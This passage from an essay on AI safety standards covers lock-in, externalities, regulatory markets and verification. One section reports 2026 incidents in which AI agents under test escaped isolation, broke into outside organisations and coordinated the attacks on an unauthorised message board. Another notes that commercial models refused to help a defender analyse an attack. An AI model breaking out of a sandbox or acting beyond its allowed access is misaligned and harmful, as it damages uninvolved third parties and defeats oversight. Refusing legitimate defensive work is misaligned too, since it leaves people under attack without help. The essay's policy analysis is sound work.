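Lock-in occurs when users stay with a standard because switching would take too much money or effort. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won through small accidents, such as a prominent typing contest whose winner happened to use it. Typists then wanted to learn the common layout and typing schools taught it, so QWERTY stayed dominant even though, in David's view, other designs were better, notably the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard.

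Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that nobody had shown QWERTY to be much worse. They considered the technical evidence weak and mixed, suggesting a disadvantage of a few per cent at most. They also pointed out that keyboards had competed vigorously in shops and typing contests, so the winner had presumably suited the typists of the time.

Both sides could be partly right. QWERTY may have been the best keyboard on sale when it won, but that wouldn't show it was better than designs nobody had yet built. Even if Dvorak is better, a trained typist may sensibly refuse to spend weeks relearning.

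New typists have nothing to unlearn, so their choices are more informative. Suppose a student expects to type for a quarter of her working day and believes that Dvorak would make her 4% faster. Learning QWERTY would then lose her about 1% of her working time. If she chooses it anyway, she must think the common layout is worth at least that much. This seems a lot for someone who will mostly use her own keyboard and can reprogram it. So either very few students believe in Dvorak's advantage, or even a network effect that looks weak can keep a standard in place.

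Economists still disagree about whether QWERTY locked out a better keyboard layout, even though typing speed is easy to measure. Showing that AI developers are locked into a worse safety standard will usually be harder, because safety is harder to measure than typing speed. Wide adoption of a standard is not evidence of lock-in, since most developers would also follow it if it were the best.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue more generally that owners and contracts can solve many of these problems. In the example of the ten developers, an owner of B could pay the first mover 6 to make up for its loss, the second 4 and the third 2. The fourth would then need only a token payment. The owner would spend a little over 12 to bring about a move worth 30, and could recover the money through licence fees. This works less well for a safety standard that nobody owns, because nobody can collect the fees.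 A government or a foundation could make the payments instead.

### One mobile phone standard or several

Mobile telephony allows a rough comparison between mandating a standard and letting standards compete. Most European countries had their own analogue networks in the 1980s, and a subscriber's phone might not work in the next country. The European authorities required a single standard, GSM, for the second generation of phones, which were digital. The United States let operators choose, and they used four standards: GSM, TDMA, iDEN and CDMA.

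Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, report that Europe had more than a million GSM users by the end of 1993, whereas the American regulator didn't finish its first auction of frequencies for the new services until March 1995. By then every European country had at least one GSM operator. Part of Europe's lead comes from when governments released the frequencies, so having one standard can't explain all of it.

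Americans could call one another even when their mobile networks used different standards, because the networks were interconnected. Interconnection supplied the most important network effect without a common standard. By 2003, CDMA, TDMA and GSM each had nearly nationwide coverage. A single standard still had advantages, because travellers could use the same handset in more places and manufacturers could make equipment in larger numbers at a lower cost per unit.

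The rivalry also let operators try CDMA. It could usually fit more calls into the same frequencies than GSM, and its networks offered more and better data services. Both main third-generation systems, including WCDMA, which Europe favoured, then used coding derived from CDMA. If every government had required GSM, no operator could have shown that CDMA worked on a commercial network, and European operators might have lacked the technology they chose next.

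At the end of January 2003, the third-generation system CDMA2000, favoured by existing CDMA operators, had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide, while WCDMA had 160,000. The gap reflected the value of an installed base at least as much as the quality of the technology. CDMA operators could upgrade their networks fairly easily, while WCDMA was incompatible with almost everything in use and had been on sale for little more than a year. Gandal and colleagues left open whether Europe or the United States had done better, since the answer also depended on other rules, such as who pays for a call.

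*Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009) offers a reason why competing standards might produce more innovation. In its model, two firms each spend money to try to improve their technology. If they share a standard, both get any improvement, so a firm's spending is wasted whenever its rival succeeds. With separate standards, a firm that succeeds alone can bargain from a stronger position, and one whose rival has succeeded still gains by catching up, so both firms invest more.

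They may then keep separate standards until somebody succeeds and only then agree on one, even though sharing from the start would have raised their immediate profits. Cabral and Salant find conditions in which waiting is also better for customers and for society as a whole. In such cases, a government that required one standard too early would get agreement on a worse technology.

The same could happen if AI developers agreed on a method of isolating agents before anyone had found a good one. But the model assumes that the inventor of a better technology profits from it. If customers don't pay more for better isolation, having two standards may lead to no more research than having one.

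### Which AI safety standards have network effects

Safety standards differ a great deal in how much one developer gains from another's choice.

Test results have a strong network effect because each result is more useful when there are others to compare it with. If ten developers each test one model and all use the same test, a customer can compare any of the 45 pairs of models. If five use one test and five use another, the customer can compare only 20 pairs. The risk tiers in the 2025 company frameworks did not give outsiders a common measure for comparing models.

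A common test also has a drawback that a telephone network doesn't. If every developer relies on one test, a single loophole that models learn to exploit can mislead all of them. Developers could sensibly share one test for comparison and also run others of their own choosing, since the network effect doesn't require them to use only the common one.

Incident reports are more useful when combined because serious failures are rare. If each of ten developers sees a particular failure once in ten years, it will occur about once a year among all of them, but nobody will notice the pattern if the reports describe it in incompatible ways. An adapter could convert dates and categories between formats, but it couldn't recover facts that one format didn't include, such as which permissions an agent had when it failed. Several company frameworks already provided for incident reports in 2025, so agreeing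 on a few common fields would build on existing practice.

Content provenance marks record where an image or text came from. A mark in a file's metadata is of little use if the program that opens the file can't read it, just as a computer is of little use without software. Makers of these programs will give priority to marks that many AI systems produce. China set a mandatory labelling standard, GB 45438, for its own market in 2025. Elsewhere, competing marks don't necessarily divide users into separate networks, because a program can read two kinds of mark at some additional cost.

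Much the same applies to agent identification, which lets an AI agent show a website who operates it. Developers have little reason to issue an identifier that few websites check, and websites gain little from checking it until many agents carry it. A new scheme could therefore fail even if both sides would benefit from it. But websites can accept more than one identifier, as shops accept more than one kind of payment card, which leaves room for a second scheme.

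Certification has weaker network effects. Auditors and buyers already know ISO/IEC 42001, which gives it an advantage over newer standards. The European standard EN 18286 benefits instead from the AI Act, which gives it legal effect from a known date. Companies can all prepare for that date without guessing whether others will follow, so the law helps them coordinate, as a pact does among the ten developers.

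Rules about a company's staff have hardly any network effect. An executive risk officer at one company doesn't do the job better because a competitor has appointed one too. Having the same roles across companies may bring small gains, such as a larger pool of experienced candidates, but these don't justify giving every company the same organisation chart.

These differences matter for the regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield propose, in which government sets the required outcomes and private regulators compete to achieve them. The regulators could use different methods for supervising staff without causing much trouble. If they also used different units for reporting failures, the government would find it hard to tell which of them was achieving the required outcomes.

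### Helping adopters coordinate

Suppose a government correctly believes that the ten developers stuck on A would each get 3 more if they all used B. It could ban A. It could also host negotiations for a pact, pay the first few developers to move, or publish an adapter. Unlike a ban, these options would leave a developer with unusual needs free to stay on A.

The milder measures also partly protect against the government's own mistakes. If half the developers in fact value A at 14 and B at 2, they will refuse to sign the pact, which is evidence that the government misjudged what they value. A ban on A would move them to B anyway. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a developer might also refuse in the hope of being paid more, but it is better than what the government would get from a rule that nobody can decline.

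This example leaves out the clinic whose records an escaped agent could reach. The loss of 30 from staying on A falls on the developers themselves, and they can end it by agreeing to switch. For the clinic to have a complaint against A, someone would have to show that A makes escapes more likely or more damaging, and the complaint would be just as strong if only one developer followed A. The network effect might then explain why developers don't leave A on their own. It would also make a justified ban easier on developers, since one forced to move alone would lose 6, but ten forced to move together would each gain 3.

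A supporter of uniform rules could object that outsiders benefit from coordination too. The clinic would be safer if developers pooled their incident reports, but developers may ignore that benefit when choosing a format, much as firms in Katz and Shapiro's model ignore what buyers would gain from compatibility. This is a good argument for requiring a few common fields in every report, but not for banning a format that includes those fields and adds others.

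## Which harms fall on third parties

The clinic in the isolation example could be harmed by a choice it had no say in. Economists call such a loss an externality, a cost or benefit to someone outside a decision that isn't reflected in the decider's own costs and gains. Many complaints about weak AI standards concern other kinds of loss, such as those to customers or competitors. The difference matters because customers and competitors can usually respond in ways the clinic can't.

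### Pigou's definition and Coase's objection

The classic definition of an externality comes from the economist Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*. Person A provides a paid service to person B and, in doing so, helps or harms other people. A can't charge those who benefit, and those who suffer can't make A compensate them. Under the last condition, a break-in by an agent would not be an externality if the clinic could reliably collect its full loss from the developer, because the developer would then count that loss among its own costs.

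Pigou's wording, read strictly, requires a paying customer. A developer testing an unreleased agent doesn't have one yet, so the broader definition above suits AI better.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that restraining the party that causes a harm also harms that party, so the question is which harm to allow. Economists who followed Pigou had usually asked how to restrain the party causing the harm. In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle trample a neighbour's crops, and adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth a year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he will keep that steer only if it earns him more than $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so he will again keep it only if it earns more than that. When bargaining costs nothing, the herd is therefore the same size whether or not the rancher is liable, and the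 law affects only who pays whom.

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, agree on terms and check that everyone keeps to them. A factory's smoke may affect too many people for them all to bargain, and Coase accepted direct regulation as one possible answer. The clinic is in an even worse position than the factory's neighbours, because they can at least see the smoke.

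### Losses that are not third-party harms

A developer that follows the cheaper filter rule may cut its prices and take customers from a competitor that follows the gap rule. Economists call the competitor's loss a pecuniary effect, because it arises only through prices and sales. Suppose the competitor used to make a $1 million profit selling a hospital a system for $10 million, and the hospital now buys an equally good one elsewhere for $8 million. The competitor loses its profit, but the hospital saves $2 million. If the new seller is cheaper only because it exposes outsiders to escaped agents, those outsiders have a complaint. The competitor's loss, however, would be the same if the new seller were simply more efficient. Pigou left "producers of like services" out of his definition and discussed them in a separate chapter.

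A firm that buys a contract assistant without knowing that it misreads 5% of contracts also suffers a loss. But the firm is a party to the sale and could choose another product if it had better information. The clinic could not opt out of the filter rule even if it knew more about it.

Network effects are harder to classify. When one of the ten developers leaves standard A, each developer still on A loses a benefit of 1, and the one that leaves has no reason to care. This loss is an externality under the broad definition, and Katz and Shapiro used the word in the title of their 1985 paper. But the remaining developers are not third parties, because they chose A themselves, and there are few enough of them to bargain in the way Coase described.

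### What Mill's harm principle adds

Even if a standard does society more harm than good, we still have to ask whether anyone may forbid it. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a test, which he based on the harm principle. Society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for that person's own good. Mill left people free to affect others who had given their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

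The adopter of a standard can therefore consent only for itself. A hospital may accept the risk that an AI agent will damage the hospital's own computers, but it can't accept the same risk on behalf of a clinic across town. This holds even if every developer and every customer agrees to the filter rule, since the clinic is neither. Wide voluntary adoption of a safety standard shows that it suits the adopters, but not whether the people exposed to its failures would accept it.

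Mill counted the probability of damage as well as damage itself, so the clinic can object before a break-in happens. He thought harm to others was necessary to justify interference but not always sufficient. Someone who wins a competitive examination hurts the other candidates, but Mill thought they had no right to be spared that harm unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. By the same reasoning, the competitor that lost the sale has no claim against a cheaper rival that competes honestly.

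Coase and Mill can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a stricter rule would cost a developer $12 million and spare outsiders $9 million in harm. Coase's comparison favours the laxer rule, even if nobody compensates the outsiders. Mill, a utilitarian, would have weighed the costs too, but his principle at least makes the outsiders' lack of consent a reason to consider interfering. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to bear such risks would object to the laxer rule even though it costs less overall.

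### The $40 million standard

Suppose a strict standard costs a developer $40 million and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 0.5%. An accident would cost the developer $500 million and outsiders $10 billion, and the outsiders can't recover any of their losses.

| In $ million | Lax standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the standard | 0 | 40 |
| Developer's expected loss from an accident | 10 | 2.5 |
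| Outsiders' expected loss from an accident | 200 | 50 |
| Total for the developer | 10 | 42.5 |
| Total for everyone | 210 | 92.5 |

The strict standard costs $40 million but saves the developer only 1.5% of $500 million, or $7.5 million. It saves society as a whole 1.5% of $10.5 billion, or $157.5 million. The developer therefore chooses the lax standard, which leaves it $32.5 million better off and society $117.5 million worse off.

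The strict standard is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than about 0.38 percentage points. If it cut the chance from 2% to 1.7%, it would save everyone combined $31.5 million, which is less than it costs, so requiring it would be a waste.

Coase's bargain would solve the problem in principle, but too many people would have to take part. If the $10 billion loss would fall evenly on ten million people, each should be willing to pay up to $15 for the strict standard, or $150 million in total, far more than the $32.5 million the developer would need. But nobody is going to collect $15 from each of ten million strangers, many of whom have never heard of the developer, and each of them would do best to let the others pay.

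A right to compensation might not be enough either. If the developer is worth only $2 billion, it can lose no more than that, whatever a court orders. The strict standard would save it at most 1.5% of $2 billion, or $30 million, so the developer would still choose the lax one. Lawyers call a party that can't pay what it owes "judgment-proof". Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that the worst AI risks create an extreme version of this problem, because few parties, if any, could be held to account after a large enough catastrophe.

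### Hard cases

Suppose a chatbot gives a user bad advice about a medicine, and she falls ill. She chose the chatbot, so she is a badly informed customer rather than a third party. She may have a strong complaint about deception, since Mill requires consent to be "undeceived". If she passes the advice on to her father and he falls ill, his illness is an externality. Her own illness would also be an externality if a hospital had chosen the chatbot and she had no say.

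A child who uses the same chatbot also deals with the company, but Mill limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", so the child's agreement doesn't settle whether a government may intervene. Whether the harm is an externality depends on who counts as having made the decision. An economist who treats the family as a single buyer will say it isn't, because the parents feel the child's loss as their own, while one who treats the child as a separate person will say it is, at least where the parents don't fully take that loss into account. Either way, a government can justify protecting child users on the grounds that they are unable to choose for themselves.

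An AI-aided attack on a bystander is a much clearer externality, even though a criminal carries it out rather than the developer. Pigou's definition depends on who bears the cost, not on who is to blame. The encyclopedia article *Pigovian tax* reports that he counted the extra police and prisons needed because of drunken crime among the costs of selling alcohol that sellers don't pay. The criminal's role affects the size of the externality. If the attacker would have done the same damage with another company's model, a stricter standard at the first company would not have prevented it.

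The hardest case is the release of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the weights. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that India's cybersecurity agency has found attackers using freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. But released weights also help people who never paid for them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in this July. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with released weights.

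Releasing weights has both positive and negative externalities, and people who agree on the definition can still disagree about the balance. Hugging Face isn't neutral, because its business depends on openly shared models, but its experience is still good evidence that a strict misuse safeguard can hurt someone under attack. Hugging Face added that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

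Damage to the whole industry's reputation is only partly an externality. If customers leave one developer for another after an accident, the second gains what the first loses. If they learn that all AI agents are riskier than they thought, developers lose sales they made only because customers had underestimated the risk. Society loses only if customers also abandon safe products. Even then, the victims are developers, who can organise and set rules for themselves. A government should be wary of blocking a rival standard on these grounds, since established companies can easily describe an unwelcome competitor as a threat to the industry's reputation.

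The last case is a developer that shortens its safety tests because a competitor is about to release a model first. The sales the developer loses to the competitor are a pecuniary effect. If the shortened tests lead to an accident that hurts outsiders, their loss is an externality of the developer's own decision. People disagree about whether the competitor shares responsibility for the accident by creating pressure to release sooner.

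### AI agents that reached outsiders in 2026

The clinic's problem was mostly hypothetical until this summer, when several organisations disclosed that AI agents under test had targeted the systems of people who had no part in the tests.

Hugging Face reported its break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later added that the models had used four accounts on four other services. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had also taken over part of an application belonging to a customer of the cloud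 company Modal.

OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in released products to measure what the models could do without them. Outsiders therefore depended on OpenAI's isolation of the test, which failed, and on their own defences. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

OpenAI found that one of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance, and testing resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. Three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents coordinating the attack on Hugging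 Face over several days on an unauthorised message board. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so the account of what went wrong in May is mostly OpenAI's own.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into three real organisations, beginning in April. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model's harmful code ran on 15 systems, whose owners included a security firm the model didn't know existed. Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company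 that ran the test environment. Both companies had thought the environment was sealed, and the models had been told so. Anthropic had switched off its usual misuse filters and monitoring, though the models kept their safety training. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, left internet access on and turned the developers' filters off so that its tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to trick a volunteer who maintains public software into accepting malicious code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking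 during testing* (2026) says that a second testing organisation reported incidents the same day, and that some of the attempts described in the two reports succeeded.

In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that models under test had also read confidential records at Indian organisations, none of which had detected the intrusion. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, reports that models reached Australia's Medicare statistics service and a research organisation as well.

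All of these are full externalities except AISI's failed attempts, which are better described as risks of one. The Indian and Anthropic cases also show that victims may struggle to get compensation, because they can't claim for an intrusion they don't know about. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of the hacking only because the companies involved chose to disclose it. Both want licensed private verifiers, and Freedman runs an organisation that promotes them. Their claim fits Anthropic's case well but fits the July break-in less well, because Hugging Face would have reported that intrusion anyway, though perhaps without learning whose agents were responsible.

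These incidents should not be used directly as accident rates in the formula. They occurred in about one in 23,500 of Anthropic's runs (six in total) and one in 12 of AISI's (ten in total), but AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and some of them reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. A very low rate per run can also be misleading, because a developer that carries out more than a hundred thousand runs can still have several incidents.

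### Would a different standard have prevented the harm?

The filter rule (approved addresses only) and the gap rule (no outside connection, plus a break-out test) are invented, but they are close enough to real practice for a rough comparison.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended connection | Only a channel for installing software | None | Open internet |
| What failed | Models got around the restriction | A connection was open by mistake | Agents misused the access they had |
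| Likely effect of the filter rule | Little, since it resembles what OpenAI had | Protection, if someone had set it up correctly | Depends on which addresses were approved |
| Likely effect of the gap rule | Removes the channel the models used | Break-out test should find the open connection | Rules out the test as designed |

The gap rule would probably have helped in all three cases, for different reasons. OpenAI's rule on connections was too weak. Anthropic already intended to have no connection, so a stricter rule would have helped only if someone had checked that the environment complied with it. The warnings at OpenAI in May suggest also requiring that testing stop after any unexplained internet access until someone with authority understands it. That might have prevented the July break-in under either rule.

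Keeping on the safeguards used in released products might also have worked. Anthropic says its safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states in a heading that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Both companies are making claims about their own products. Blocking the model would also defeat the purpose of a test meant to measure its full ability. A standard could instead require the monitoring to keep running and alert staff without restricting the model inside the test. AISI now plans monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope as they happen.

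The simplest remedy would be to tell the model clearly which systems it may attack. Anthropic thinks this would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its tests. But Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* cites earlier METR research in which telling models not to cheat on tasks made almost no difference. If a developer relied on instructions alone, outsiders' safety would depend on the model's obedience, which the developer was still testing.

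Stricter isolation can also harm third parties. If a sealed test makes a model look less capable than it is, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak, and far more people could be exposed to the released model than to the test. This is an example of Coase's point that preventing one harm can cause another, and here both harms fall on bystanders. It favours applying the gap rule to routine tests and allowing an internet connection for the few that need one, as long as someone justifies and monitors it.

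## Competing verifiers chosen by the companies they check

A break-out test would probably have found the open connection in Anthropic's test environment. The gap rule requires such a test but doesn't specify which verifier should run it. One firm might attack the network for two weeks, while another might spend an afternoon on it and issue the same certificate. Under most current proposals, the developer would choose and pay the verifier.

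### How a regulatory market works

Clark and Hadfield proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019, and Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, developed the idea further. Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to buy the services he describes. The market works as follows:

1. A government decides what outcome it wants. It can set a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
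2. Private organisations work out methods for achieving the outcome and apply for licences. They may be companies or nonprofits.
3. The government licenses several of them in each field, after judging whether their methods would work.
4. Every company in the field must hire one. It can choose which, and can switch later.
5. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients and monitors them. The government may also authorise it to collect fines.
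6. The government keeps measuring results. If a regulator's clients fall short, it can restrict, suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

Companies choose a regulator by its cost and efficiency. In theory, the regulators don't compete on how well they protect the public, because each must achieve the outcome set by the government or lose its licence. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to achieve it gains clients, and this prospect is supposed to attract investors, as well as engineers who would never work for a government agency. The theory depends on the government noticing when a regulator has become cheaper by failing to achieve the outcome.

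A government can measure the safety of self-driving cars by counting crashes. Outcomes are much harder to measure in Hadfield and Clark's main AI example, where firms test whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons, because a government can't wait for attacks to happen and then count them. Instead, a group of experts would decide whether a firm's testing "warrants high confidence" that the model is safe from such misuse. Hadfield and Clark describe this as oversight of outcomes, but the experts would mostly be judging the firm's testing methods.

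A regulatory market could also cross borders. In another of their examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for unequal treatment of different groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one asks panels of people to judge individual cases. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts, and a company picks one with licences in the countries where it wants to sell. The countries don't have to agree on a method, or even on a definition of fairness.

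### Why not leave it to standards bodies?

Standards bodies already compete, but Clark and Hadfield expect this competition to fade. Each body wants everyone to use its standard, and once they do, it has little reason to keep improving it. A private regulator would still have a reason to improve, because it could lose clients in any year.

Their 2026 article also criticises AI standards for lacking technical detail. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, leaves each company to decide what fairness means and how to measure it. When a standards body does supply the detail, the article argues, it may settle a political question without any authority to do so. An ISO technical report on bias offers statistical measures, but courts and regulators decide whether discrimination has occurred by applying law to the facts of a case. This wasn't a concern when a private institute wrote safety standards for steam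 boilers in 1836, because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing boiler explosions on riverboats. The public also can't easily get access to the new standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them, under a licence that forbade sharing.

The political complaint is more persuasive for standards on bias than for standards on isolating agents, since hardly anyone wants an agent to escape. People can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it, and a committee of company engineers is poorly suited to settle that. But a licensing agency may not do much better. If appointed experts decide what "high confidence" means, most citizens will have little more influence over them than over ISO, though they can at least vote out the government that appointed them.

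### Making verification voluntary

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a voluntary version. Private bodies under government supervision would certify developers, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of an AI model. Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation.

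Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a system in which a state or federal government sets goals and authorises independent verification organisations (IVOs) to develop the technical criteria. A developer that meets an IVO's criteria earns a seal of approval, and a state could add protection from lawsuits to make the seal more attractive. States could also recognise one another's IVOs, much as they accept one another's driving licences. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by a Fathom author in the Washington Examiner, compares verification to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a company kept its promises.

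Under a voluntary scheme, a strict verifier can lose a client to a laxer one or to no verifier at all, which is why the seal needs a reward. But protection from lawsuits is an awkward reward for safety, because it reduces *h*, the developer's own loss when something goes wrong. If victims can't sue, a certified developer has less reason to pay for a safeguard that would further reduce the risk of misuse but that its IVO doesn't require. Weil similarly objects that a liability shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns the shield.

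### Two state laws and a federal bill

California's SB 813 became law in September 2026 without the liability shield. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of successive versions. In an early one, certification was a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later one offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final text, an audit that follows one of the state's identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but lawmakers later passed this weaker version.

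*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. No developer has to hire an IVO. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may charge the developer market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result of the assessment.

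The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO on grounds such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. The law's list of grounds doesn't include what later happens with the systems an IVO assessed. If a verifier followed its methods faithfully but kept passing dangerous models, the agency would have to argue that the results cast doubt on the verifier's competence, which is on the list. Each IVO must still report its standards and methods every year, so outsiders may be able to compare verifiers as Stelling and colleagues compared company frameworks.

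Connecticut passed its law in the spring. According to Weil, it creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely. A developer can still shop around among five verifiers, but the department should find five easier to monitor than fifty.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is closest to Hadfield and Clark's market. Introduced in July, it would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to retain a licensed IVO. Applicants for a licence propose their own benchmarks and methods, and an Under Secretary of Commerce must find every element of the plan adequate.

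An IVO would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to hide a bad report. It would recommend corrections and then give an opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model.

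The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report serious faults, but it may also tempt them to list every minor one in case it matters later.

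### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. A lax standard can pass this test even when a stricter one would be well worth its cost. In the example of the $40 million standard, the lax standard left $210 million in expected accident losses. It would still pass for a model with benefits of $1 billion, although the strict standard would save almost four times what it costs.

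The test determines whether the model is worth having, but the dispute between two standards is usually about whether an additional precaution is worth taking. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, as Coase did. Customers may enjoy most of the $1 billion while strangers bear most of the risk. A verifier could also attract clients by estimating the benefits optimistically. The Under Secretary could reduce these problems, because the bill also calls for minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and verifiers' assessments.

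The test would not cover many third-party harms. A risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or damage property worth over $1 billion. The escape in the isolation example costs outsiders $500 million, so unless it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, a verifier could ignore the clinic's losses and still comply with the bill. Developers would have to report a loss of control over a model, but a report would come too late to prevent the damage.

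### Developers choose and pay their judges

Weil's central objection applies to all these schemes. Verifiers depend on developers for repeat business, and developers prefer verifiers that pass them, so a strict verifier may lose clients to a lenient one.

Supporters of verification often answer by citing Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private body that has tested electrical products for more than a century. Manufacturers choose to pay UL, yet its mark is widely trusted. Weil replies that the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they look for the mark, and manufacturers want a test buyers trust. UL also earned its reputation while working for fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. The clinic has no way to reward a developer for choosing a strict verifier.

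The comparison suggests that the objection is weaker for some standards. The buyer of a contract assistant has reason to ask which verifier tested it and how, so a developer that looks for a lenient verifier may lose the sale. But buyers hardly care who tested the isolation and misuse safeguards, or how.

Hadfield and Clark would answer that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil argues that this brings back the original problem, because the government can't tell that a verifier has been too lenient without experts who can second-guess its technical judgments. If it had enough of those experts, it could check the developers itself. He would rather make developers carry liability insurance, so that the insurer loses money when it assesses the risk wrongly.

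The federal bill, by contrast, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier that carelessly passed a dangerous model might lose its licence, but it would owe the victims nothing. A supporter could reply that nobody would enter the business if a single claim might exceed everything the verifier owned. That is a fair point, but it would justify a limit on damages at least as well as near-total immunity.

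### The most lenient verifier that people still believe

Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole showed in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006) that developers may have reason not to choose the most lenient evaluator. In their model, the owner of a technology picks an evaluator, and users decide whether to adopt the technology after seeing the verdict. Users know how sympathetic each evaluator is to owners. They learn nothing from the endorsement of an evaluator that approves everything, so the owner wants the most lenient one whose approval will still persuade them.

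Suppose an AI product's net value to a buyer is equally likely to be anything from −12 to 8. The average is −2, so nobody buys without a certificate. A verifier that cared only about buyers would pass products worth more than 0, or 40% of them. A second verifier passes everything above −8, or 80% of products. Buyers would just barely be willing to rely on its certificate, because the products it passes are worth 0 on average. The developer will choose this second verifier, and half the products it certifies will leave their buyers worse off.

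A product with a weaker reputation might be worth anything from −16 to 4. Its verifier has to reject everything below −4 before buyers will trust it, so only 40% of such products pass. Developers with good reputations can therefore use laxer verifiers, which means a lenient verifier doesn't prove that a product is bad. Developers with weaker reputations have to submit to stricter verifiers or win buyers over with concessions, such as a lower price. A 2007 study by Benjamin Chiao, Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole found this pattern in the rules of standards bodies. Bodies friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them and tended to handle higher-quality standards.

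In the model, buyers are fairly well protected from harm because they can refuse to trust a verifier that is too lenient, but third parties have no such protection. If buyers don't care whether an agent can escape, a verifier that skips the break-out test will charge less, and its certificate will be just as persuasive to them.

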